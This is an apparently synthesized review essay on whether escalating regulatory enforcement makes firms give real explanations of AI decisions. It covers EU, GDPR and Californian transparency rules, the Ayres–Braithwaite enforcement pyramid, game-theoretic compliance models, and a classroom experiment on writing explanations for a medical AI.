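# Does escalating enforcement of AI transparency rules produce real explanations or only formal compliance?

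## Explanation duties, two kinds of compliance and the enforcement pyramid

AI transparency rules, or *transparency mandates*, are laws that require a firm to disclose something about an AI system, such as that a customer is talking to a machine, which data a developer trained a model on, or why a bank's software rejected an application. An *explanation duty* is a transparency mandate that requires a firm to explain how a system works or why it reached a particular decision. The European Union has an extensive set of transparency mandates, and California and other American jurisdictions have their own.

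Under *responsive regulation*, an influential theory of enforcement, regulators should begin with persuasion and turn to harsher measures only against firms that do not comply. The theory draws on research in coal mines and nursing homes, where inspectors can directly observe what the law protects. Explanations are harder to inspect, because a firm can publish every sentence the law requires without those sentences being true or useful to readers. It is not obvious that the threat of a larger fine changes that.

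### Four audiences

Whether a disclosure is good depends on who is meant to read it. In *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral thesis on EU technology law, Söderlund (2025) separates transparency for individuals from transparency for oversight bodies and argues that enforcement depends above all on what the oversight bodies get to see. For AI rules, it helps to divide individuals further into people a system helps make decisions about, people who use a system or come across its output, and the public at large.

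The person affected by a decision has the oldest protections. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, an organisation that makes certain automated decisions about people must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them the significance and likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require this even if nobody asks, and Article 15 requires it on request. By default, Article 22 bans fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where an exception such as explicit consent applies, the person can demand human intervention and contest the outcome. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, part of the law's preamble. This left room for a long argument about how much explanation individuals are owed, which courts have begun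 to settle.

The EU's AI Act is more direct. Its Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and the decision's main elements. Evans, Nance and colleagues (2025), in *Explain Yourself*, point out that this duty falls on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, although most of the Act's burdens fall on the *provider*, the firm that develops it. Only the deployer knows what role the output played. The duty applies even if a human took the final decision, so long as it was based on the system's output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) explains that the right covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III (critical infrastructure excepted), and only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful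 to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

In the United States, the duty to explain credit refusals predates the software it now covers. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant an adverse action notice with its specific reasons, either at once or on request. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) adds that guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, increasingly treats explainability as part of fair lending.

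Article 50 of the AI Act gives users less, because it requires disclosure that AI is present but no explanation. Providers must build chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Deployers must label deepfakes and tell people when a system is used to infer their emotions.

The disclosures owed to the public mainly concern training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets on their websites. The summary must cover twelve listed topics, according to a court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Article 53 of the AI Act likewise requires providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different tasks, to publish a summary of their training content. Large language models are one example.

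Finally, regulators get technical documentation that nobody else sees. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) lists this documentation among the Article 53 duties, along with a copyright policy and the training-data disclosure. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models.

### What applies in December 2026

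| Audience | Rule | Who owes what | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person affected | GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 and 22 | Organisation using the data: logic and consequences of automated decisions | Applies |
| Person affected | AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer: role of the system, main elements of the decision | Little practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
| Person affected | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender: specific reasons for a refusal | Applies |
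| User | AI Act, Article 50 | Provider and deployer: notices, labels, machine-readable marks | Applies since 2 August 2026; marking by older systems since 2 December 2026 |
| Public | California AB 2013 | Developer: summary of training datasets | Applies since 1 January 2026; appeal pending |
| Public | AI Act, Article 53 | Provider: summary of training content | Applies since 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
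| Regulator | AI Act, Article 53 | Provider: technical documentation | Same dates as the training summary |

In July 2026, the EU adopted an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were both late. The rules for the uses in Annex III, which include credit assessment and employment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved to 2 August 2028. Article 50 received only a short grace period. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that this period covered only the marking duty, for systems already on the market before August 2026, and ran until 2 December 2026, which has also passed.

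The amending law left the wording of Article 86 unchanged, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, shows no separate date for it, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 applies. But the right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027. Systems already in service by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. On that wording, a bank that installs a scoring system in 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could go for years without owing anyone an Article 86 explanation. For now, a European whose loan application fails has to rely on the GDPR.

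The Californian law is in force but under attack. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025. It argued that the law violates its free-speech rights and would expose trade secrets, as Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reported when a federal judge refused to block enforcement in March. The appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

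### Formal and substantive compliance

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because a vendor's scoring system rates the applicant too low. The bank could send a letter that reads "insufficient score". Or it could write that repayments on existing debts take up 45% of the applicant's income, that the applicant missed two payments last year, and that it would have approved the loan if repayments were below 35% of income. The first letter gives the applicant nothing to correct or dispute. With the second, the applicant could spot that one of the missed payments was a bookkeeping error, or pay off a credit card and apply again.

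*Formal compliance* means that the required document, notice or label exists and has the required parts, whatever its quality. Some authors call it symbolic or cosmetic compliance. *Substantive compliance* means that the disclosure is accurate and its intended reader can use it for the law's purpose. An inspector who checks only that the bank sent a notice would pass both letters.

A legislator can tighten the formal requirements. In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars a lender from simply reporting that the applicant missed a qualifying score. The lender must give reasons, and an inspector can check that they are there, but this doesn't establish that they are the right ones. A bank might pick "high existing debt" from a standard list when the applicant's postcode was what lowered the score. Such a letter looks just like one that gives the real reasons.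 It is arguably worse than a letter that reports only the missed score, since the applicant may spend a year paying down debts that had nothing to do with the refusal. Catching it takes *verification*, which means checking whether a disclosure is true and usable rather than whether it exists.

A long explanation can also be uninformative. Evans and colleagues describe British guidance that distinguishes explanations of process (how an organisation built and governed its system) from explanations of outcome (why this person got this result). A bank could add ten pages on process to the score letter, and the applicant would know no more about why they got that score.

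Accuracy also matters because a true account can show that the system itself is wrong. Evans and colleagues recall a hospital triage model that rated asthma patients as low-risk for pneumonia. Those patients had died less often in the training data, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. Researchers caught the mistake because they could read the model's rules. A fluent, reassuring explanation from an opaque system would have hidden it.

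None of this requires bad faith by the bank. It depends on its vendor for information about the scoring system, and Evans and colleagues warn that major vendors may not supply more than they already publish. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which works through a credit-scoring case, finds existing methods of generating explanations inadequate and argues for a broad reading of "explanation". The quality of explanations can also vary between applicants to the same bank. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses language models that justify their decisions less well to some demographic groups than to others, which can satisfy the letter of a transparency rule and still defeat its purpose. If that happens in lending, an inspector who reads a handful of good letters learns little about the rest.

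The same gap exists for the other audiences. According to Popular AI, an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok learned from a particular drawing may find a dataset's source and collection dates in an AB 2013 summary, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. A summary can therefore comply fully with the statute without answering the illustrator's question. Similarly, a regulator may receive a complete technical file that describes last year's version of the model.

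### The enforcement pyramid

If the authorities are unhappy with the bank's letters, they must decide what to do first and what to do next. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gave the answer that regulators still cite, the enforcement pyramid. Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, wrote the book to get past a stale dispute between supporters of strong regulation and supporters of deregulation. Braithwaite had first proposed the pyramid in an earlier study of coal mine safety, *To Punish or Persuade*, and he recalls that the name "responsive regulation" dates only from his work with Ayres.

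Their example has six layers:

1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil fine
4. criminal prosecution
5. a temporary suspension of the firm's licence, or a plant shutdown
6. permanent revocation of the licence

The agency starts at the base and moves up a layer when the one below has failed, which is called *escalation*. It moves back down when the firm corrects its behaviour. A firm that can see the harsher layers above it is expected to prefer cooperating early. The intermediate layers are needed because a regulator whose only power is drastic can rarely use it. For example, an agency that can only take a television station off the air will, in practice, leave most offences unpunished.

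The area of each layer of the pyramid represents that response's share of all enforcement activity. The pyramid narrows because most cases end in persuasion and very few reach the tip. Ayres and Braithwaite add a bolder claim, that a more severe *top sanction* makes the base wider still, because the agency needs harsh measures less often. They found some support in a comparison of 96 Australian regulators, which identified a cluster they called "benign big guns", bodies such as the central bank and the broadcasting tribunal that had enormous powers but never or hardly ever used them. As they acknowledge, the comparison could not show that these agencies achieved more than others. An agency might also leave its powers unused because it is timid, or because the industry has captured it. The narrowing is a prediction about a well-run agency, so a narrow tip does not prove that firms are complying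 well.

They offered the six layers only as an example, which they wrote might suit workplace safety, the environment or nursing homes, but not banking. They also sketched a companion pyramid for whole industries, which runs from self-regulation up to detailed state rules with automatic punishment. In a later summary, Braithwaite described starting at the base as a presumption.

EU law provides most of the enforcement pyramid for the bank in the example. A data protection authority can issue warnings and reprimands, fine the bank up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and order it to stop the automated scoring. Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and have their models withdrawn from the market.

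### From the pyramid to the explanation

Escalation up the pyramid depends on someone noticing that the step below has failed. A nursing home inspector can notice a neglected resident, but an authority that only counts letters will find nothing wrong with a bank that sends "insufficient score" to everyone, and will never escalate. If it does escalate, the bank has a strong incentive to fix whatever the authority measures, which may be whether the bank gives reasons rather than whether they are true. The question is whether escalation moves AI developers and deployers from formal to substantive compliance, or only gets more firms to produce the required text faster.

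An ideal study would subject some developers to escalating enforcement of an explanation duty, spare others, and then compare what each group disclosed with what its systems actually do. The available evidence is more scattered. Theoretical work identifies what a firm would have to want, and an enforcer would have to know, for escalation to work. Laboratory experiments can vary the strength of enforcement, but usually with people standing in for firms. In surveys and interviews, real managers explain why they comply. Studies of sanctions in other industries follow real penalties, often with an outcome that is easier to measure than the quality of an explanation. The most closely related evidence comes from field audits of New York City's law on hiring algorithms, court cases that individuals have brought over automated decisions, and the short record of enforcement against AI developers.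 Technical tests of explanations matter for all of these, because an enforcer who cannot tell an empty explanation from a real one does not know when to escalate.

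## Theory: why escalation should change a firm's behaviour and what it assumes

The enforcement pyramid is based on a simpler rule called tit-for-tat. The enforcer cooperates with a firm until the firm cheats, then punishes it, and goes back to cooperating as soon as the firm complies again. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that this rule should make cheating unprofitable for firms that care only about money, and should keep people inside a firm who want to do the right thing willing to do it. Both arguments apply only partly to AI explanations.

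### The repeated game

The argument about money comes from game theory. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, modelled enforcement as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. The firm chooses whether to comply or evade. The agency chooses whether to enforce flexibly, overlooking technical breaches, or to insist on every rule. Scholz put rough figures on the four outcomes for a case of air pollution:

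| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm pays $2 million, pollution falls by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million, pollution falls by 125 tons |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million, pollution falls by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million, pollution falls by 75 tons |

Two of the cells draw on Californian cases that Scholz investigated. In one district, a firm and its regulator agreed on changes to the production process that cut emissions by more than the legally required scrubber (a device that cleans exhaust gas) would have, and for less money. In another, a firm fought a similar rule for years, then complied formally by installing the smallest scrubber the law allowed and running it as inefficiently as it could.

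If the firm and the agency meet only once, evasion costs the firm less whether the agency is flexible or strict, and strict enforcement removes more pollution whether the firm complies or evades. The firm therefore evades and the agency is strict (bottom right cell), although both would do better if the firm complied and the agency were flexible (top left cell).

*The evolution of cooperation* (1981), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton, used a mathematical model and a computer tournament to show that cooperation based on reciprocity can take hold among self-interested players who may meet again. The usual payoffs in this literature are 5 for cheating a cooperative partner, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual cheating and 0 for cooperating with a partner who cheats.

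Suppose the agency plays tit-for-tat and the firm considers cheating once. It gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round the agency punishes, and the firm, which has gone back to complying, gets 0 instead of 3. After that the truce resumes. If the firm gives the next round a weight of *w* compared with this one, cheating costs it 3*w* and gains it 2, so it keeps cooperating only if *w* is at least two thirds. Cheating for good is easier to deter. It brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worse than a steady 3 as soon as *w* passes one half. (With Scholz's dollar figures, both thresholds are one half.)

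The weight combines the firm's patience with its estimate of how likely a next round is. A start-up that expects to be sold or wound up within a year may give the next round almost no weight. Long gaps between visits also lower the weight. A firm that values next year at 90% of this year would give a visit four years away a weight of about 66%, just under the threshold.

The calculation also assumes that the agency notices every time the firm cheats. If it notices only a fraction *d* of the time, the expected loss from cheating once falls to 3*wd*, and *w* times *d* must reach two thirds. An agency that notices half of all cheating can't meet that condition, however patient the firm is. Scholz was aware of the problem, and in his example of an opportunistic firm, the agency unknowingly accepts weak measures because it relies on the firm's own estimates of how much pollution they remove.

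### Watching firms according to their record

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington suggested how an agency with few inspectors and small fines could still get some compliance. He wanted to explain why most American firms seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, even though inspections were infrequent and fines rare. In his model, the agency sorts firms into two groups by their record. It seldom inspects the first group, and moves any firm it catches cheating into the second, where it inspects often and fines violations. A firm can return to the first group by passing an inspection.

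Suppose compliance costs a firm 5 per round. The agency inspects a tenth of trusted firms and half of watched firms each round, and fines a watched firm 8 if an inspection finds it cheating. The expected fine under watch is 4, which is less than the cost of complying, so a firm that considered only the current round would never comply. But a watched firm that keeps cheating stays under watch and pays an average of 4 per round indefinitely. If it instead complies until it passes an inspection, and cheats only while trusted, it spends a sixth of its time under watch and pays an average of about 0.8 per round. It therefore complies under watch to return to the trusted group, which is inspected less often.

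In the same example, the firm still cheats for the other five sixths of the time, so the scheme has limits. Experimenters have since tested the model in the laboratory. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes, 1998), a survey of environmental enforcement, lists information problems, limits on penalties and evasion by firms as the difficulties agencies face. Harrington's scheme helps with the limits on penalties but does much less about information, because it depends on each firm's record being accurate. An authority could sensibly reserve expensive technical audits for banks with a bad record on explanations, but if it built that record by counting explanation letters, it would put the wrong banks in the trusted group.

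### Dialogue and attitudes

Braithwaite came to tit-for-tat from almost the opposite starting point. *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* explains that Scholz's firms minimise regulatory costs, whereas most companies in Braithwaite's theory obey the law most of the time simply because it is the law. He thinks every company has contradictory commitments to profit, law and responsibility, and that different ones prevail at different times. An enforcer who only persuades will be exploited when profit prevails, but one who mostly punishes will offend people who were trying to comply and may teach a whole industry to resist.

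The evidence for this came from interviews and observation in mines, drug companies and nursing homes. Ayres and Braithwaite report that profit-making nursing homes often agreed to expensive improvements in places where the regulator never prosecuted anyone. Managers said they agreed because it was the law, or because the inspector was right about what residents needed. Ayres and Braithwaite also concede that people quite often talked about responsibility without acting responsibly, and that their fieldwork cannot show how common each motive is.

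Ayres and Braithwaite argue that punishment can backfire. In their example, a taxpayer has misread a rule and claimed too much. If the auditor treats the claim as an honest mistake, the taxpayer apologises and repays, but if the auditor threatens a penalty, the taxpayer stops thinking about what the law requires and concentrates on winning. They cite psychological research, including a review of over 50 studies, in which conspicuous rewards, surveillance or deadlines weakened people's later motivation. Much of this research involved children and college students, so applying it to a bank's compliance department is a guess.

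*From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (Parker, 2021) distinguishes two effects of the enforcement pyramid. The prospect of escalation makes early cooperation rational, and once a firm is talking to the regulator, appeals to responsibility may work. Trying gentle measures first also makes later coercion look fair, so it does less damage to people's sense that they ought to obey. Researchers have since tested parts of this theory with surveys of firms.

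For explanation duties, the attitudinal argument is arguably more promising, because it doesn't require the enforcer to check every text. A credit manager who comes to believe that applicants deserve usable reasons will rewrite the letters even if no inspector reads them. Conversation also gives the regulator information. Braithwaite often saw mine safety directors and nursing directors take an inspector aside, point out a hazard and show files proving that head office had refused to pay for repairs. An engineer who knows that a lender's stated reasons have little to do with its model could do the same, and would be more likely to confide in a regulator who had been reasonable so far. None of this helps if the manager believes the letters are already good.

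### What makes the top sanction credible

A firm may stall even when it expects to comply eventually. Ayres and Braithwaite take this point from a model by Langbein and Kerwin, in which a rational firm holds out because negotiation postpones its costs and may win it concessions. Stalling has its own cost if penalties and inspections increase the longer the firm waits. The enforcement pyramid is supposed to provide that increase, provided that the firm believes the enforcer will keep escalating.

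Firms may believe a regulator has more or less power than it legally does. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a study by Keith Hawkins of British water pollution inspectors, whose prosecutions led only to trivial fines. The inspectors relied on bluff, presenting enforcement as unstoppable and stressing the humiliation of appearing in court. Such a bluff may fail the first time a firm hires good lawyers. An agency with large powers can also damage its own reputation, as when the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal called it "a toothless tiger" in 1987 because of gaps in its legislation. Ayres and Braithwaite are most critical of America's workplace safety regulator, which in their view imposed many petty fines with no serious penalties to back them up, and so lost firms' cooperation without deterring them.

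The AI Office's power to have a general-purpose model withdrawn from the market is a very severe sanction. If thousands of businesses have built products on the model, the Office is unlikely to use that power over a vague training-data summary, just as a regulator is unlikely to take a television station off the air over a minor offence. Fines, as an intermediate sanction, will probably matter more, along with the Office's willingness to pursue at least one contested case in public and win it.

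Some firms will not respond to any threat. Ayres and Braithwaite want these firms to face sanctions that remove their ability to do harm, such as the loss of a licence. For the bank, that would mean an order to stop automated scoring. The order would protect later applicants from unexplained refusals, but it wouldn't give anyone an explanation.

### Outside groups

Repeated dealings between the same people make it easier for a firm to cooperate with its regulator, but also to win the regulator over. Ayres and Braithwaite call this the central dilemma of cooperative enforcement. Rotating inspectors or requiring them to follow fixed rules reduces the risk of corruption but makes cooperation harder.

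Their solution, which they call *tripartism*, is to bring in a public interest group as a third player. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. It can punish a firm directly if the regulator fails to act. Rival groups should be able to compete for its place, to keep it honest. Ayres and Braithwaite want the group to stop a regulator from tolerating a firm that cheats, but not to block every accommodation, since everyone is better off when a regulator stops insisting on pointless rules with a firm that is doing its best. They describe their case as purely theoretical.

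Outsiders can do a good deal to help enforce explanation duties, but how much depends on what they can see. A rejected applicant can tell when a letter explains nothing, but not when its explanation is false, and a consumer group that has only the letters faces the same limit. Access to the scoring model would help the group, but vendors are likely to object that this exposes trade secrets.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models a similar role for journalists and other commentators. The players in its game are developers, regulators, users and commentators. Users can follow a commentator's advice on whether to adopt an AI system, so an unsafe developer exposed by a commentator can lose customers even if the regulator does nothing. The paper concludes that this "soft" regulation depends on managing the incentives and costs of good commentary.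 The mechanism also depends on an assumption, built into the payoffs, that a commentator who pays for an investigation always finds out what the developer did, although finding out that an explanation is false may be the hardest part of exposing it.

### When an empty explanation is the cheapest choice

Most of these models give the firm two options, to comply or to cheat, but a firm with a duty to explain has at least three. It can publish nothing, an empty explanation or a useful one. The numbers in the following illustration are invented.

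Suppose publishing nothing costs the firm 0, a formal disclosure without substance costs 1 and a substantive one costs 5. The enforcer catches a missing disclosure with probability 0.5, since anyone can check whether a document exists. It catches a formal disclosure without substance with probability 0.02. The firm chooses the option with the lowest total of production cost and expected fine.

With a fine of *F*, silence costs 0.5*F* and a formal disclosure costs 1 + 0.02*F*, so formal disclosure becomes cheaper once the fine passes 1/0.48, or about 2.1. Substantive disclosure becomes cheaper than formal disclosure only when 0.02*F* exceeds its extra cost of 4, which requires a fine above 200. Between those two thresholds, raising the fine does not change the quality of what firms publish.

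If the enforcer learns to catch empty disclosures with probability 0.3, the fine needed to make real explanations worthwhile for the firm drops from 200 to about 13.3.

| Fine | Total cost of silence | Formal disclosure, 2% detection | Formal disclosure, 30% detection | Substantive disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 | 16 | 5 |
| 250 | 125 | 6 | 76 | 5 |

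If one unit is €50,000, a fine of 200 units is €10 million. The GDPR allows fines of that size, but an authority would have trouble defending one as proportionate to a vague letter.

Escalation doesn't solve the problem of low detection. With one check a year and a detection rate of 2%, the firm would wait 50 years on average for its first conversation with the authority. At 30%, it would wait a little over three years.

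All of this assumes that the firm can buy a substantive explanation for 5. A bank whose vendor won't reveal how the score works may be unable to produce such an explanation at any price. In that case, no fine will make the bank explain the score accurately, and a large enough fine will only persuade it to stop using the system. A bank that could switch to a more open vendor can comply, but at a higher cost.

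In this example, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the detection rate, because only their product matters. In practice, there is more room to raise the detection rate, from 2% to 30% here, because law and politics limit how high fines can go.

Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, give a further reason to favour detection. In their model of financial reporting, firms worth less than a set threshold must disclose their value. A firm that illegally stays silent enjoys an inflated share price, because investors can't tell it apart from better firms. If the enforcer catches it, the firm loses the inflated part of the price and pays a penalty of ρ times that amount on top. The enforcer is more likely to catch firms far below the threshold, and a factor *q* sets how intensively it looks. Among the firms that know their value and must disclose it, the share that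 complies is

1 − 1/((1 + ρ)*q*).

When the penalty factor ρ is 1 and the probability of detection *q* is 0.6, about 17% of firms comply. Raising ρ by half, to 1.5, increases compliance to 33%, while raising *q* by half, to 0.9, increases it to 44%. Detection has the larger effect because it makes both losses more likely, whereas a bigger penalty increases only one of them.

Franke and Simons also find that enforcement can discourage good firms from disclosing voluntarily. As it drives the worst firms out of the silent group, the remaining silent firms look better to investors, so good firms have less reason to disclose. Fewer firms disclose overall, although share prices become more accurate on average. A developer that now publishes more than the law requires, to stand out from secretive rivals, might likewise publish less.

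The model assumes that whatever a firm discloses is true. It therefore covers how to get silent firms to disclose, but not the possibility that they disclose text that explains nothing.

### Objections and replies

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, list the objections most fully. They drew on fifty interviews at the British environment department, and their opening example is fisheries. Inspectors can visit only a small share of boats and landings, so the quota system relies heavily on skippers' reports of their own catches, and auditors could not determine how many breaches went undetected. AI developers who write their own transparency documents are in much the same position as the skippers, but their documents are harder to check than a catch, which an inspector at the harbour can count.

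They complain that responsive regulation offers much guidance on how to treat a firm once the enforcer has found a breach, but much less on how to find one. They add that step-by-step escalation may be wrong for catastrophic risks and may have little effect on firms that care more about competitors than regulators. Escalation can also stall inside the agency. British fisheries officials would send a written warning only if they had evidence that would stand up in court, which made this mild step nearly as demanding as a prosecution. A privacy authority would have the same difficulty if it wanted proof that a bank's explanation was false before raising the matter with the bank.

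Several regulators may also send a firm conflicting signals. A European bank that scores applicants with AI may answer to a data protection authority and a financial supervisor, and from December 2027 to whoever enforces the high-risk rules of the AI Act. Tit-for-tat works badly if the bank can't tell which of its actions provoked which response.

Braithwaite has accepted part of this criticism. As Baldwin and Black describe his later work, the regulator still begins with negotiation but then responds according to the kind of firm. Well-meaning firms get further dialogue, calculating ones get deterrence, and incompetent or irrational ones lose the ability to operate. This is sensible, but it requires the authority to work out which kind of firm it is facing, and any of the three could send the "insufficient score" letter.

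Baldwin and Black report an objection from the legal scholar Karen Yeung that the pyramid can be unfair. The regulator's response depends on how cooperative a firm is, so a cooperative lender that misled 100,000 applicants might face a lighter penalty than a stubborn one that misled ten. Written guidelines can limit such results, but they add bureaucracy and reduce flexibility.

Baldwin and Black propose that regulators respond to five things besides a firm's compliance: its attitudes and ways of thinking, the institutions around the regulator, how different regulatory tools interact, the regulator's own performance, and changes in any of these. An authority that measured its own performance would have to ask whether explanations had become more useful, not just more numerous. But the proposal would mean much more work for agencies that already lack staff, a concern Baldwin and Black raise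 themselves.

Escalation is difficult in practice, yet the enforcement pyramid is popular. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that this is because it gives practitioners a theoretical justification for the discretion they want anyway, and offers scholars a practical way to improve regulation without reopening political arguments about capitalism. Wide adoption is therefore poor evidence that the pyramid works, although this doesn't show that it fails. Mascini adds that the literature has neglected much of the original book, including its normative questions about how to regulate a capitalist economy. Parker similarly calls the pyramid only one chapter of the book and insists on the role of civil society.

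Parker described a "compliance trap" in a 2006 article about the Australian competition regulator's campaign against cartels. A regulator that cannot impose fines large enough to deter has to convince firms that the offence is morally serious. If business and politicians do not agree, firms resent the message and lobby against the regulator. The regulator then has to choose between a political fight and softer enforcement.

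In *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, Gezelius (2019) draws on earlier theory and ethnographic studies to hypothesise that tit-for-tat works best where the law matches public morality. People need to support what the law requires, accept the authority of those who made it, and agree with how it assigns blame. Where that support is missing, force that people see as unnecessary may provoke resistance.

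Transparency mandates vary a lot in how fair they seem to the people who must comply. Most bank employees would probably agree that a rejected applicant deserves an honest reason, but a developer may think that publishing a summary of its training data would help its competitors, as xAI's lawsuit against the Californian law suggests. If a regulator fines a bank for failing to explain a score that its vendor kept secret, the bank's staff may conclude that the law punishes the wrong company, and put less effort into the explanations they could improve.

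Braithwaite proposes *networked escalation* for weak regulators. In this version of the pyramid, a regulator that can't escalate alone recruits others at each step, such as campaign groups, professional bodies or other companies. Baldwin and Black quote his claim that the strengths of such groups can compensate for the weaknesses of the state, but reply that wider networks are harder to coordinate and may worsen problems of fairness and accountability.

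The network could be quite effective at improving explanations. Large banks could refuse to buy scoring systems from vendors that don't document them, which would address the ability to explain decisions as well as the pressure to do so. An insurer or auditor could demand evidence that the stated reasons match the model. But if nobody in the network can tell a true explanation from a merely plausible one, adding members only increases the pressure to publish.

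### Five conditions to test

Together, the models and objections suggest that escalation will move firms from formal to substantive compliance only under certain conditions, each of which can be tested.

1. **The enforcer can see the breach.** Somebody who can trigger a response must be able to recognise an empty or false explanation at a bearable cost. A high rate of published notices is no evidence of this. Evidence would be cases in which an enforcer rejected a complete but uninformative text.

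2. **The firm is able to comply.** The deployer needs access to the system or to adequate documentation, and some method must exist for producing an accurate account. Where this condition fails, heavier penalties should lead to withdrawn products or more polished boilerplate.

3. **Dealings repeat.** The firm must expect the enforcer to return soon enough to matter, and to remember what happened last time. A single complaint by a single applicant does not meet this condition unless an authority follows it up.

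4. **The top sanction is credible.** The firm must believe that the enforcer has the legal power, the evidence and the political backing to go further. Past use against a comparable firm is the best sign of this, although a regulator with a strong enough reputation might never need to act.

5. **The duty says what success is.** Scholz's firm and agency could be flexible about scrubbers because both could express the goal in tons of pollution. A duty to provide "meaningful information" has no such unit. Unless a law, a court or a standard settles what the reader should be able to do with an explanation, the enforcer cannot say whether the firm has cooperated, and the firm cannot tell what would bring the enforcer back down the pyramid.

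## Controlled experiments: developers and firms under stronger enforcement

Regulators can't randomly choose which banks face enforcement, but a university course can come fairly close to such an experiment. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) required graduate students to explain an AI system, enforced the requirement for one group but not another, and compared what the two groups wrote. An older laboratory experiment measured how strongly people respond to changes in inspections and fines. Its participants had money at stake but didn't have to explain anything.

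### Explaining an eye test

The 194 students were taking a course in software engineering and machine learning. They had to explain a hypothetical low-cost device that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The device uses a photograph of the eye and the patient's age and gender to grade the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients' homes.

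The researchers supplied a trained model and a dataset. Each student wrote a general explanation of the device, which could go into a handbook for nurses, and explanations of individual results, which a patient could take home as a handout. The researchers designed the task to take about eight hours.

Counting internships and research, 63% of the students had worked as data scientists and 51% as software engineers, and 29% had held one of these roles in industry. They had also just completed four hours of lectures and lab work on transparency and explanation, mostly about software tools that estimate which parts of an input influenced a model's output.

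In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six versions of a policy. The short version was a single sentence from the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding White House document. It called for plain-language documentation, the name of the organisation responsible, and clear, timely and accessible explanations of outcomes. The long version added specific requirements, such as describing the system's limitations, listing the personal data behind a decision, explaining how to report harm, and writing for untrained readers at an eighth-grade level (about age 13). Each version gave one of two purposes, protecting people's dignity or helping humans and AI work together, or gave no purpose. Students had to assess their own compliance, but it did not affect their marks.

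The second experiment took place in a different semester. All 70 students received the long list of requirements, and this time the marking scheme covered compliance.

### Wording made little difference

Students in the first experiment mostly wrote what came naturally to people with their training. They reported the model's accuracy whether or not their policy required it. Hardly any named the organisation responsible, although every version of the policy required this in its first sentence. The long list made students more likely to describe safeguards and ways to report problems, but few did either.

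The stated purpose had no measurable effect. In *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations*, a short report on the same 124 students, Tjaden (2025) adds that it was generally impossible to tell from an explanation which purpose its writer had been given.

The students also often claimed to have met requirements that they had clearly missed. Of those with the short policy, 58% claimed their explanation was effective for its purpose, compared with 28% of those with the long one, although only the long policy required evidence of this. Tjaden suggests that students may lose sight of the purpose in a long list of requirements. They may instead have seen from the list how much they had left out.

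This should worry a regulator that relies on firms' own compliance statements. The students were more reliable when they admitted failure. Nahar and colleagues agreed with their negative self-assessments more often than with their positive ones. Many students correctly admitted that they did not know how to write an accessible explanation.

### Grading improved compliance more than quality

Compliance with almost every requirement rose once it counted towards the mark. The main exceptions were the requirements for accessible language, which nearly everyone failed in both experiments. Compliance with the duty to name the responsible organisation also stayed the same, but the second policy had dropped that duty. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that grading caused the other improvements, since a generally more diligent class might have improved on this point too. The check is weak because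 students have little reason to think of a requirement that isn't in their policy.

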